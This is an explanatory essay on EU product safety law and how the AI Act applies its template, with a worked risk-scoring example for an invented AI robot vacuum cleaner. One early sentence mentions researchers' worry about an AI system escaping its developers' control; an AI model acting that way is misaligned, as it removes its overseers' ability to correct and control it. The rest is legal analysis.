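# What "safety" means in product safety law, and how it applies to AI

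## How product safety law works and where the EU AI Act fits

Product safety law governs which goods a business may sell and what it must do before selling them to keep them from injuring people. In the European Union (EU), it covers toys, lifts, medical devices and most other manufactured goods. Since 2024, the EU has also applied this approach to artificial intelligence through a regulation called the AI Act.

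In product safety law, "safe" has a technical meaning, narrower than the one common in debates about AI. An engineer who certifies a lift as safe means, roughly, that the risk of certain injuries is acceptable when people use the lift as its maker intended or in other reasonably foreseeable ways. A researcher who worries about catastrophic AI may instead be thinking of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or of a system that escapes its developers' control. Neither looks much like an injury from the ordinary use of a product. The AI Act uses the engineer's vocabulary. How far it can address the researcher's concerns depends on what its terms mean and which parts of the Act are based on product law.

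### Goals in the law, details in the standards

The EU's method for regulating products grew out of a trade problem. Each member state had its own technical rules, so a machine that was legal in one country could be illegal next door. The first remedy was to write common European rules as detailed as the national ones. The European Commission's official handbook, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), attributes the detail of this "Old Approach" to a lack of confidence in manufacturers' rigour on health and safety. Passing such rules was cumbersome because until 1986 the member states had to agree unanimously.

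In its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, which concerned a French blackcurrant liqueur, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country could keep out goods from another member state only if they failed "essential requirements". According to the European Commission, this ruling led to the idea that European law had little reason to include non-essential rules, since breaking one could not justify a ban.

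On 7 May 1985 the Council (1985), where the national governments sit, approved what became known as the New Approach. Legislation would contain only essential requirements, which are binding safety goals without technical detail. Standards organisations would write the technical specifications. These would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to the standards met the essential requirements. A manufacturer could use a different design, but then had to prove that it met those requirements.

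The same resolution set out a general clause for future product laws. Goods could go on sale only if they did not endanger people, domestic animals or property when properly installed and maintained and used for their intended purpose. A note allowed stricter wording that extended to foreseeable use, in particular to protect workers and consumers. Product safety has therefore been tied to expected use for more than forty years, and this tie causes much of the difficulty with AI.

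According to the European Commission, the method suits only fields where lawmakers can separate the goals from the technical specifications, the products are similar enough to share a set of goals, and the hazards lend themselves to standardisation. Lifts easily meet these conditions, but it is much less clear that AI does, because the same software may sort job applications in one office and draft contracts in another.

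The New Approach spread widely where the preconditions held. About 27 directives used it, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but each of the 27 covered a whole sector. Over time, their definitions and procedures came to differ, and enforcement was uneven. The New Legislative Framework (NLF), a reform of July 2008, kept the method and, according to *The Blue Guide*, a Commission slide presentation (Deli-Vidács, 2024), "brought coherence" to conformity assessment, accreditation and market surveillance. Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that a product meets the requirements. Accreditation is the vetting of the organisations that test and certify, and market surveillance is the checking of goods already on sale.

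One half of the NLF is an ordinary regulation with direct legal effect. The other half, Decision No 768/2008/EC, is a collection of model clauses (definitions, duties for manufacturers and importers, assessment procedures) that the EU institutions committed themselves to using whenever they write a product law. The Decision has no addressees and binds no company. These shared clauses are why EU laws on gas appliances and fireworks read so alike, and why the AI Act contains so much product-law language. In 2019 the EU replaced the market surveillance rules with a stronger regulation that covers about 70 product laws.

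### One lift, from design to recall

Lifts have their own law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), or Lifts Directive. It places the main responsibility on the installer, who answers for the lift's design, manufacture and installation. Most other product laws give that role to the manufacturer.

The installer must assess the risks and design the lift to take account of them. The directive's first annex, *Annex I Essential Health and Safety Requirements* (2014), sets out the goals. A car that hangs from ropes or chains must have at least two, each with its own anchorage. A further device, independent of the suspension, must prevent free fall. It must be able to stop a fully loaded car at the highest speed the installer expects, without a deceleration that would harm the passengers. The annex does not prescribe a mechanism for this device or give a figure for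 harmful deceleration. If the state of the art does not allow an installer to meet one of the objectives, the design must come as close to it as possible.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) handles the engineering detail through its technical committee on lifts, which writes the harmonised standards. An installer who follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal benefits from the presumption of conformity. The European Commission stresses on its lifts web page that the standards are voluntary and that any other technical solution is acceptable if it meets the legal requirements.

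To prove that the lift complies, the installer then assembles technical documentation, including drawings, calculations and test reports, and goes through a conformity assessment. For lifts, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. In one of the available procedures, the notified body examines the design of a model lift and either issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. The installer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and fixes the CE marking inside the car, with the notified body's identification number beside it. The CE marking is the installer's own statement that the lift complies, and no government office awards it.

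An installer whose lift complies with the directive can sell it throughout the European market, because member states may not obstruct its sale or use. Supplying the lift for use is called "placing on the market", and it triggers most of the legal duties.

Afterwards, the installer must keep the documentation for ten years and, where the risks justify it, investigate complaints. If the installer has reason to believe that a lift does not comply, it must correct the lift immediately and, if the lift presents a risk, inform the national authorities. The authorities also make their own spot checks. The Council already counted on these in 1985, because the New Approach generally forbids states to require official approval before sale. The last resort is recall, which for most products means getting the item back from the customer, but the Lifts Directive defines recall of a lift as dismantling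 it and disposing of it safely.

### The net beneath the sector laws

Many consumer goods, such as bookcases and prams, have no sector law. The EU covers them with a general statute, the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which replaced a 2001 directive. The European Commission described the directive as a "safety net". It required producers of non-food consumer goods to market only safe products where no more specific EU law applied, and it created the alert system that national authorities use to warn one another about dangerous goods. The regulation has the same role.

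The General Product Safety Regulation also serves as a safety net for some AI systems. Under Recital 166 of the AI Act, AI systems that relate to products but fall below the Act's high-risk threshold should still be safe when they reach the market, and the General Product Safety Regulation is named as the safety net for this purpose. But a recital explains a law's aim without creating duties, so whether the General Product Safety Regulation applies depends on its own terms. It covers only consumer products, which excludes software that only businesses would use.

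### The AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the draft's wording to the 2008 Decision and pointed out that its main enforcers, the market surveillance authorities, also came from product law. Recital 9 of the final text, in force since 1 August 2024, likewise calls for rules on high-risk AI to be consistent with the NLF. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) concludes that the Act is "a product safety legislation at heart" that treats AI systems as products to be made safe through common European rules.

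That description fits the high-risk rules well but the rest of the Act less well, as the table shows. The table's dates reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Product template? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and others | No. These are bans, mostly with exceptions | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for new bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
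| High-risk systems: regulated products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | AI that is a safety component of a product under one of the listed product laws, or is itself such a product, if the product needs third-party assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems: listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | AI for hiring people, detecting exam fraud, predicting criminal offences, and other listed uses | Yes in form, though the main concern is fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
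| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; marking synthetic text, images, audio and video | No. These are duties to disclose | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from systems already on the market |
| General-purpose AI models (Chapter V) | Documentation, copyright and training-data summaries; extra duties for models with systemic risk | In part. Harmonised standards could support compliance, but there is no CE marking and no notified body | 2 August 2025 |

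The Act requires very little for an AI system that fits none of these rows. Its provider and anyone who uses it professionally must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the July 2026 amendment made less strict.

High-risk AI systems reach the market in much the same way as lifts. The Act sets essential requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Standards bodies supply the detail, and a system that complies with harmonised standards is presumed to conform to the requirements. The provider carries out an assessment, signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking.

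The AI Act's goals are partly new, however. The requirements for lifts concern bodily injury, while the AI Act protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this mixture of trade law and rights protection would bring tensions. An engineer can measure how hard a falling lift car stops, but no comparable measurement exists for an unfair rejection by a hiring tool, so the standards have to find a substitute.

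The Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added it during the negotiations, after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew wide attention to such models. The chapter imposes duties based on what a model can do, whereas product safety law starts from what a product is for. The AI systems that most worry safety researchers are built on general-purpose models, so the part of the Act most relevant to their concerns is one of the parts that least resemble product law.

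### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I, which lists the product laws behind Article 6(1), has two sections, and the AI Act applies differently to products under each. Section A now contains eleven NLF-type laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products, together with the sector law. For example, a company that fits a lift with an AI system to detect people in the doorway would have to meet both sets of requirements if the system counts as high-risk, but through the single conformity assessment that lift law already requires.

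Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, such as cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. The Act classifies an AI system in these sectors as high-risk, but almost none of its provisions apply to it. The high-risk requirements apply to these products only once the EU writes them into each sector's rules. The Act therefore treats AI in a car quite differently from AI in a toy, although Smuha names toys, cars and medical devices together as examples of Annex I products.

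The July 2026 amendment moved machinery, including industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament and Council said they wanted to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation while keeping a consistent level of protection. The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Protection for people who work near these robots will depend on how closely the new requirements follow the AI Act's. The change for Section A is more limited. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a sector law already gives equivalent protection, so that companies can skip the matching requirement of the AI Act.

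### Systems and models, providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. It defines a system as one that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

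The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider, the counterpart of the manufacturer, develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how these categories combine for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. When an agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and each has its own provider. Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company builds a recruitment agent on it, and a supermarket chain uses the agent to screen applicants. The laboratory is the provider of the model and must follow the Act's chapter on general-purpose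 models. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is a listed use, and must complete the product-style procedure. The supermarket chain is the deployer. One company can also hold several roles, as OpenAI does when it offers a chatbot built on its own models.

National authorities oversee most AI systems, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office also generally supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or corporate group.

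The parallel with lifts holds for the first two roles, since the Lifts Directive also sets separate duties for those who make safety components and those who install the finished lift. It does not hold for deployers, because EU law leaves lift maintenance to national authorities, whereas the AI Act puts duties on deployers directly. Public authorities, for instance, must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. Lawmakers evidently doubted that a check at the point of sale would be enough, because the effects of AI depend so heavily on who uses it and on whom.

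### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

By early December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and chapter on models all apply. Its core rules on high-risk systems, the part of the Act that most resembles product safety law, do not apply yet.

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to the regulated products in Annex I. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

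The standards for high-risk AI are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service with updates to October 2026. CEN and its sister body for electrical engineering, CENELEC, missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

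In principle, the lack of standards need not have delayed the AI Act's requirements. The Council wanted essential requirements to be precise enough for certification bodies to work from them directly, even without a standard. In 2026, legislators evidently did not believe that companies could work directly from the AI Act's requirements at a reasonable cost. The delay may be an ordinary early problem in a new field. A more worrying possibility is that requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy or effective human oversight mean little until someone specifies what they require, in which case the standards bodies are settling questions that the law left open.

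The high-risk rules will apply to a system that reached the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Under the amendment's recitals, a company that lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. Software rarely stays the same for long, so many AI providers will need to determine which updates count as significant.

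## What "safe" means: an acceptable level of risk of certain harms

A software update matters to product safety law when it could make a safe product unsafe, so the law must distinguish safe products from unsafe ones. For consumer goods, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) makes this distinction. Known as the General Product Safety Regulation, it covers what the laws for specific sectors do not. Article 5 allows businesses to sell only safe products, and Article 3 classifies every product as either safe or dangerous. A safe product can still injure someone because the definition allows for some risk.

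### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(2), a product is safe if using it poses no risk, or only small risks that are acceptable and leave consumers' health and safety well protected. The legal text sets this out as several separate conditions.

The definition begins with "any product", which under Article 3(1) covers any item that a business supplies, free or for money, if it is intended for consumers or they are likely to use it anyway. A power tool designed for builders is covered once DIY shops sell it to the public. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) also count apps and chatbots as products, although other branches of law are less settled on whether they are.

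The assessment covers "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", so a manufacturer must account for how people will predictably use the product, including some uses that the instructions advise against.

The words "including the actual duration of use" mean that a product's safety also depends on how it ages. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contains risk assessment guidelines for national authorities, gives the example of electric blankets. Their thin cords become fragile after about ten years, even if nobody has ever used the blanket, and a short circuit can then set the bedclothes on fire. The manufacturer has to consider, before selling a blanket, that it may become dangerous as it ages.

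The central phrase allows "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut vegetables can also cut people. According to the European Commission, the minimum is probably much lower for a toy than for a chainsaw, which is known to be so dangerous that users need solid protective equipment. The same probability of the same injury can therefore be lawful in one product and unlawful in another, depending on what the product is for.

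To be consistent with Article 6(2), "minimum" has to mean something like "no more than the use justifies", rather than the lowest risk that anyone could achieve. Under that article, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one is on sale or because the manufacturer could have made it safer.

The risks must also be "considered acceptable", but the definition does not specify by whom. The manufacturer decides first, in an internal risk analysis before sale. If a European standard cited in the Official Journal covers the risk, products that follow the standard are presumed to conform, so its drafters have in effect already decided. Market surveillance authorities can still act against such a product if they have evidence that it is dangerous. Where no presumption applies, Article 8 lists other factors for assessors to consider, including other standards, the state of the art, industry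 codes and "reasonable consumer expectations concerning safety", so acceptability depends partly on what people have come to expect.

The definition ends with "a high level of protection" for the health and safety of consumers, a phrase from the EU treaties. The definition does not mention property, privacy or equal treatment.

### The assessment factors in Article 6

Article 6 lists what an assessor must take into account. This includes the product's design, packaging, warnings and instructions, and the people likely to use it, particularly children, older people and people with disabilities. These factors make up much of the list and would have applied equally well to household appliances decades ago. The assessor must also consider whether the product's appearance could mislead people. For example, a child might bite a bar of soap that looks like a cupcake.

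Other items are included because of software. Evroux (2023) explains in *General product safety regulation* that it was unclear under the old directive whether "safety" included cybersecurity, or whether the rules covered AI, standalone software and updates. A study for the Commission also found that products with machine learning could change after sale, so a product that was originally safe might become riskier. The Commission considered a narrower reform that would have left software out, but preferred a full revision that included it.

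The regulation now requires an assessor to consider how a product affects other products likely to be used with it, and how they affect it. These other products include items outside the product that "determine, change or complete" how it works, such as an app that controls a heater. The European Commission gives the example of a program, or an update to it, that overworks a device's processor until the device overheats.

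When the nature of the product requires it, the assessment also covers cybersecurity features that protect against outside influences, "including malicious third parties", if those influences could affect safety. The manufacturer of a connected heater must therefore consider the risk that a hacker turns it on while the owner is away. Consumer product safety does take some deliberate wrongdoing into account, but this factor concerns attacks on the product. An owner who uses a product to attack somebody else raises a different problem.

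The last item on the list is "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product", again where the product's nature requires it. The regulation does not explain how to assess them. Its recitals call for a new risk assessment when a software update substantially modifies a product in a way that affects safety. That works for updates that arrive on a particular day, but it is less clear what should prompt a new assessment when a product adjusts itself a little every week in response to its owner's habits.

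### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm in the product itself. The European Commission gives the example of a drain cleaner containing sodium hydroxide. The hazard is that the liquid is highly corrosive, and the harm would be a skin burn or permanent blindness. Wearing gloves and protective glasses makes the harm much less likely, but the hazard remains because the liquid is just as corrosive.

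The General Product Safety Regulation defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard will cause harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines it in nearly the same way but leaves out the hazard, referring only to the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. The AI Act uses the words "harm" and "hazard" but defines neither. European Commission guidance that draws on the older Toy Safety Directive interprets harm broadly, to include damage to property and the environment as well as injury and damage to health.

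A product can also create a risk by failing to protect people from another danger. The European Commission gives the example of reflective jackets that drivers put on after an accident. If the reflector strips are poor, oncoming drivers may not see the person wearing the jacket, even though the jacket itself cannot hurt anyone. A sunscreen labelled as factor 30 that has a protection factor of only 6 can lead to severe sunburn. Many AI products would belong in this group, such as a home monitor meant to detect when an elderly person falls.

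Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The order of those measures matters in EU law. According to the European Union, a product's design and features should provide most of its safety, and warnings and instructions should deal with the remaining risk. For example, a manufacturer who could fit a child-resistant cap cannot print "keep away from children" on the bottle instead.

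### Tolerable, acceptable and unreasonable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, published by the two main international standards bodies, gives the committees that write safety standards a common vocabulary. Its 2014 edition defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that is accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society. The guide also discourages drafters from using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

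Guide 51 and the General Product Safety Regulation both treat safety as a threshold of risk. The guide is more explicit about where the threshold comes from. An engineer can estimate how often a machine guard will fail, but can't determine by measurement how many failures a society should tolerate.

The AI Act follows the same model for high-risk systems. Article 9(5) requires the provider's risk management measures to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no scale for measuring acceptability. The provider, who runs the risk management system, makes the first judgment. Standards for high-risk AI would normally set out the basis for that judgment, but most are unfinished, so "acceptable" has little settled meaning so far.

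The double test in Article 9(5) of the AI Act differs from the usual practice for consumer goods. When a consumer product has several hazards, authorities normally treat the highest single risk as the risk of the product. The European Commission explained that they don't add the risks up because an assessor could easily invent hundreds of injury scenarios, and the total would grow with each one. The AI Act nevertheless requires the overall risk to be acceptable as well as the risk from each hazard, so an AI system with twenty individually acceptable hazards could in principle fail the test.

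Article 9(3), however, limits the risks in question to those that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. On a literal reading, a grave risk that no design could reduce would not count in the assessment. That would be odd, because in ordinary product law an unacceptable risk that nobody can design out is a reason not to sell the product. The wording does not settle the question, but a more natural reading is that the paragraph divides up responsibility, so that providers do not have to manage risks that only deployers or governments can control.

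In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 protects the public against "unreasonable risks of injury", including death, personal injury and serious or frequent illness. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission can impose a mandatory safety standard, it must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce such a risk, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. In *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a case about bicycle standards, a federal appeals court compared this to the balancing used in accident law. The severity of the injury, weighted by its likelihood, must outweigh the harm that the rule does to manufacturers and consumers.

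Costs are an explicit part of the American test, but they enter the EU's definition only indirectly, through the risks "compatible with the product's use". The American agency must justify a mandatory standard before imposing it, and the Act contains no general duty to sell only safe products, although companies must report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The EU does impose a general duty, which applies to every consumer product from the start, including products that no regulator has considered.

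### Scoring the risk of a robot vacuum cleaner

The EU has an official method for rating risks as low, medium, high or serious. It is in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024 and builds on the 2019 guidelines. National authorities use the method when they have found a dangerous product and must decide how urgently to warn the other member states.

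The scale does not separate safe products from dangerous ones. The European Commission warned in 2019 that manufacturers should not use the method "just to avoid serious risks", because their products have to be safe. A medium-risk product may well be unlawful if its use does not justify that risk.

An assessor first describes a harm scenario, the sequence of events that leads from the product to the harm. It has at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this causes an accident or another adverse effect, and somebody suffers harm. The assessor may divide the scenario further, into at most five steps. This limit is sensible because each extra step multiplies the estimated probability by another fraction, which can make almost any accident look improbable. One of the Commission's examples from 2019, about plastic covers for electrical sockets, had seven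 steps.

The 2019 guidelines also show where the fractions come from. In one example, a user knocks in a nail with a hammer whose head is too weak. Based on a test of the metal, the assessor puts the chance that the head will break during the hammer's lifetime at 1/10. If it breaks, the chance that a flying piece hits the user is 1/10, based on how much of the space in front of the wall the upper body takes up. The piece hits the head in 1/3 of those cases and an eye in 1/20 of those, again based on area. The overall probability that a piece hits the user's eye is therefore 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20, or 1/6,000.

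The same method can be applied to a household product with AI. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner uses a camera and image recognition to steer around people. It fails to recognise an older resident standing at the kitchen counter and stops right behind her. She steps back, falls over it and breaks a hip. The product and all the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Step | Invented probability |
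|---|---|
| At least once in its lifetime, the robot fails to recognise the resident and stops behind her | 1/5 |
| She does not notice it | 1/10 |
| She steps back and trips over it | 1/10 |
| She cannot catch herself and falls to the floor | 1/4 |
| The fall breaks her hip | 1/20 |

Multiplied together, these give 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/40,000.

Severity is rated on a scale of four levels. Level 1 is harm that first aid can deal with. Level 2 may require a hospital visit, but the person recovers more or less completely within six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay, with effects that last longer than six months or a permanent loss of function. Level 4 covers death, severe disability and harm to reproduction or offspring. The 2019 guidelines, which list injuries one by one, put a broken hip at level 3.

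The European Commission combines the two values in this grid:

| Probability during the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
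| Above 1/100,000 | Low | Low | **Medium** | High |
| Above 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A probability of 1/40,000 lies between 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, so the vacuum cleaner's risk in this scenario is medium. The assessor would then try other scenarios, such as a child catching a finger in the brush, and report the highest risk level found. A less likely accident can pose a higher risk. In the socket cover example, a burn was three times as likely as a fatal shock, but the risk from the burn was low and the risk from the shock was serious.

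The medium rating is not very stable. If every robot of this model made the recognition error at least once in its lifetime, the overall probability would rise to 1/8,000 and the risk level to high. If the error were ten times rarer than assumed, the probability would fall to 1/400,000 and the risk level to low. The 2019 guidelines recommend this kind of check, called a sensitivity analysis, and suggest using the higher risk level when the result changes easily. An authority that followed this advice would probably treat the vacuum cleaner as high-risk.

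The authority might also skip the calculation. Under the regulation, a product is presumed to pose a serious risk if it is linked to probable harm at level 3 or 4, the danger is inherent in the product, and users either cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves or have not been adequately told how. It is arguable whether a noisy, visible machine on a kitchen floor meets these conditions, and the answer could affect the result more than any of the five fractions.

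The calculation does not include the number of machines sold. The figure of 1/40,000 applies to one robot over its lifetime. If the manufacturer sold four million, the invented figures would imply about a hundred broken hips, but the risk level would still be medium. According to the European Commission, authorities should consider the number of users later, when they decide what to do. A lower risk may then still call for quick action. This two-step approach suits hammers, which break one at a time, better than robots, because a faulty update can change the first fraction in the table for all four million robots at once.

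### What the method needs as input

The risk calculation requires a specific product with an expected lifetime, a type of user, a foreseeable use, a hazard, a path from the hazard to the harm, and a probability for each step on that path. The European Commission suggests using test reports, accident statistics, complaints, recalls and experience with similar products as evidence, and recommends discussing the result with three to five colleagues from different fields. If someone estimates the probability of a whole scenario at once instead of step by step, the Commission calls the result a "guesstimate".

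Much of this evidence will be missing for a new product, and under the guidelines a lack of reported accidents should not be taken as a sign of low risk. Even for ordinary goods, the numbers depend on who chooses them. In *Safety Gate*, its web page on the alert system, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) describes product risk assessment as "a subjective process" that authorities should document well.

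AI makes the evidence harder to get. A laboratory can test the metal of one hammer head and learn something about every hammer from the same batch. To estimate how likely the robot's recognition error is, an assessor would need data from several years of use in real homes, with their bad light, pets and dark carpets. The manufacturer may have such data, but an update to the recognition software can make it obsolete. The method is also less useful for products with many uses. A chatbot that will discuss anything has no obvious "shortest path to harm", the regulation's phrase for a good scenario, and an assessor could write scenarios for only a tiny part of what people do with it.

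When a product's risk can't be reliably quantified, the General Product Safety Regulation relies on the precautionary principle. The European Commission explains that businesses must take precautions when there is reason to doubt that a product is safe for human health. The principle sets no threshold for how much doubt is enough.

### Which harms count

Physical injury is the typical harm. The 2019 guidelines list more than twenty types of injury, from superficial cuts to amputations, and even specify the area of a bruise in square centimetres. They have no entry for depression, anxiety or psychological trauma. The closest entries are epileptic seizures and nervous system disorders caused by long exposure to chemicals.

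The law has since moved towards including mental health. The recitals of the General Product Safety Regulation quote the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. They also state that an assessment should consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. The European Commission's guidelines state more specifically that a product's design and foreseen use should not harm consumers' cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. The recitals and guidelines are not binding, but they influence how authorities read the word "health" in the definition of a safe product.

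The scoring method has changed a little in the same direction. In 2019, the middle step of a scenario had to be an accident. Since 2024, it can also be an "adverse effect on an individual's health or safety", which need not be sudden. The severity levels are general enough to include mental illness. For example, a depression that keeps someone from working for eight months would seem to reach level 3, because it affects functioning for more than six months. The probabilities are harder to estimate. Many people become depressed for reasons unrelated to a product, an app's effect may build up over months, and people who are already unwell may use the app more. An assessor would need a study that compares users with similar non-users, since the probability can't be estimated from simple geometry, as it might be for a hammer blow.

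The EU's Toy Safety Regulation of 2025, which replaces a 2009 directive and applies from August 2030, explicitly includes mental health in the health of children that a toy must not endanger. The manufacturer's safety assessment must consider mental health risks from digital toys where relevant. A talking doll that runs on a language model would therefore need an assessment of how its conversations might affect a child, as well as whether its eyes could come off. The eyes can be tested with a small cylinder, since no small part of a toy for children under three may fit entirely inside it, but the regulation provides no established test for the conversations.

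For AI inside other regulated products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a similar view of health. They explain when an AI system is a safety component, which depends partly on whether its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Harm to health includes illness, injury, chronic disease and mental harm, such as psychological trauma that makes it much harder for someone to manage everyday life. An AI feature that only annoys or upsets its user would therefore not count as harming their health.

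The draft also lists what does not count as endangerment: reputational harm, purely financial loss, minor service degradation, and inconvenience without a safety hazard. If a household robot's AI recorded its owner in an embarrassing moment and sent the video to the neighbours, or lost the owner's savings through a faulty payment function, the damage to the owner's reputation or finances would not make the AI a safety component. The exclusion applies only to this route into the high-risk category. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, for example, is on the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses, although the immediate harm from a wrong assessment is financial.

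The rules differ on whether damage to property counts as harm. Guide 51 counts it, and so does the AI Act's test for safety components. The definition of a safe consumer product refers only to health and safety, so a washing machine that ruins clothes but never hurts anyone is not dangerous under that definition. For products under EU sector laws, the European Commission has authorities also assess risks to other public interests those laws protect, such as the environment, animals, property, public security and economic transactions. The severity scale has a separate column for these harms, where level 4 is a large negative effect that is "irreversible in several aspects".

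In practice, safety also covers bystanders, though the wording of the law is less clear. The definition refers to consumers, and someone walking past a garden where another person is using a chainsaw is not a consumer in the ordinary sense. The 2019 guidelines treat anyone nearby as a consumer, because a splinter can hit a passer-by who has no protective glasses. This reading covers people whom a delivery robot might run over. It is harder to apply to people who never come near the product, and harder still to apply to harm to society as a whole.

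### Fundamental rights as a product requirement

Under the AI Act, a provider's risk management should cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety (*Recital 65*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Ho-Dac's *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the reference to fundamental rights in the Commission's original proposal "unprecedented" in legislation of this type. Earlier product laws protected health, safety and some other public interests, while fundamental rights were mainly a matter for constitutions and courts.

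Some participants in the debate that Ho-Dac describes want to keep fundamental rights out of standards because, in their view, those rights belong to the EU's constitutional order. The drafting process gives them some support. Private organisations write the harmonised standards, no parliament debates them, and the Official Journal does not publish their full text. It would also be unusual for a committee of engineers and company representatives to decide how much unequal treatment a hiring tool may produce.

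A deeper objection is that rights cannot be traded off like injury rates. Product law can accept a 1/40,000 chance of a broken hip because the risk is spread over many users, who all benefit from the product, and because nobody has chosen the victim. A right belongs to each person separately. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, treating the other 39,999 applicants correctly does not justify it. EU law therefore has a different test for restrictions of rights, which does not involve multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. When the European Union banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images in July 2026, it had to justify limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It argued that the limits had a basis in law, left the essence of those freedoms intact and were proportionate.

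Defenders of the AI Act's approach point out that a court usually hears about a violation after it has happened, and only if the victim complains. An applicant filtered out by software may never learn that software was involved, let alone why it rejected her. Product law places duties on the provider before the first sale, when changing the system is still fairly cheap and nobody has been harmed. For example, the Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, under strict conditions to find and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

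Ho-Dac sides with those who defend using standards to protect fundamental rights. Ho-Dac argues that the high risks of certain AI systems are largely risks to fundamental rights, so a standard for reducing them would miss much of its purpose if it ignored those rights. Ho-Dac also expects standards to make developers more aware of rights they might otherwise never consider. But Ho-Dac calls it regrettable that the draft Act and the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies both tied standards to fundamental rights without explaining how standards should address them.

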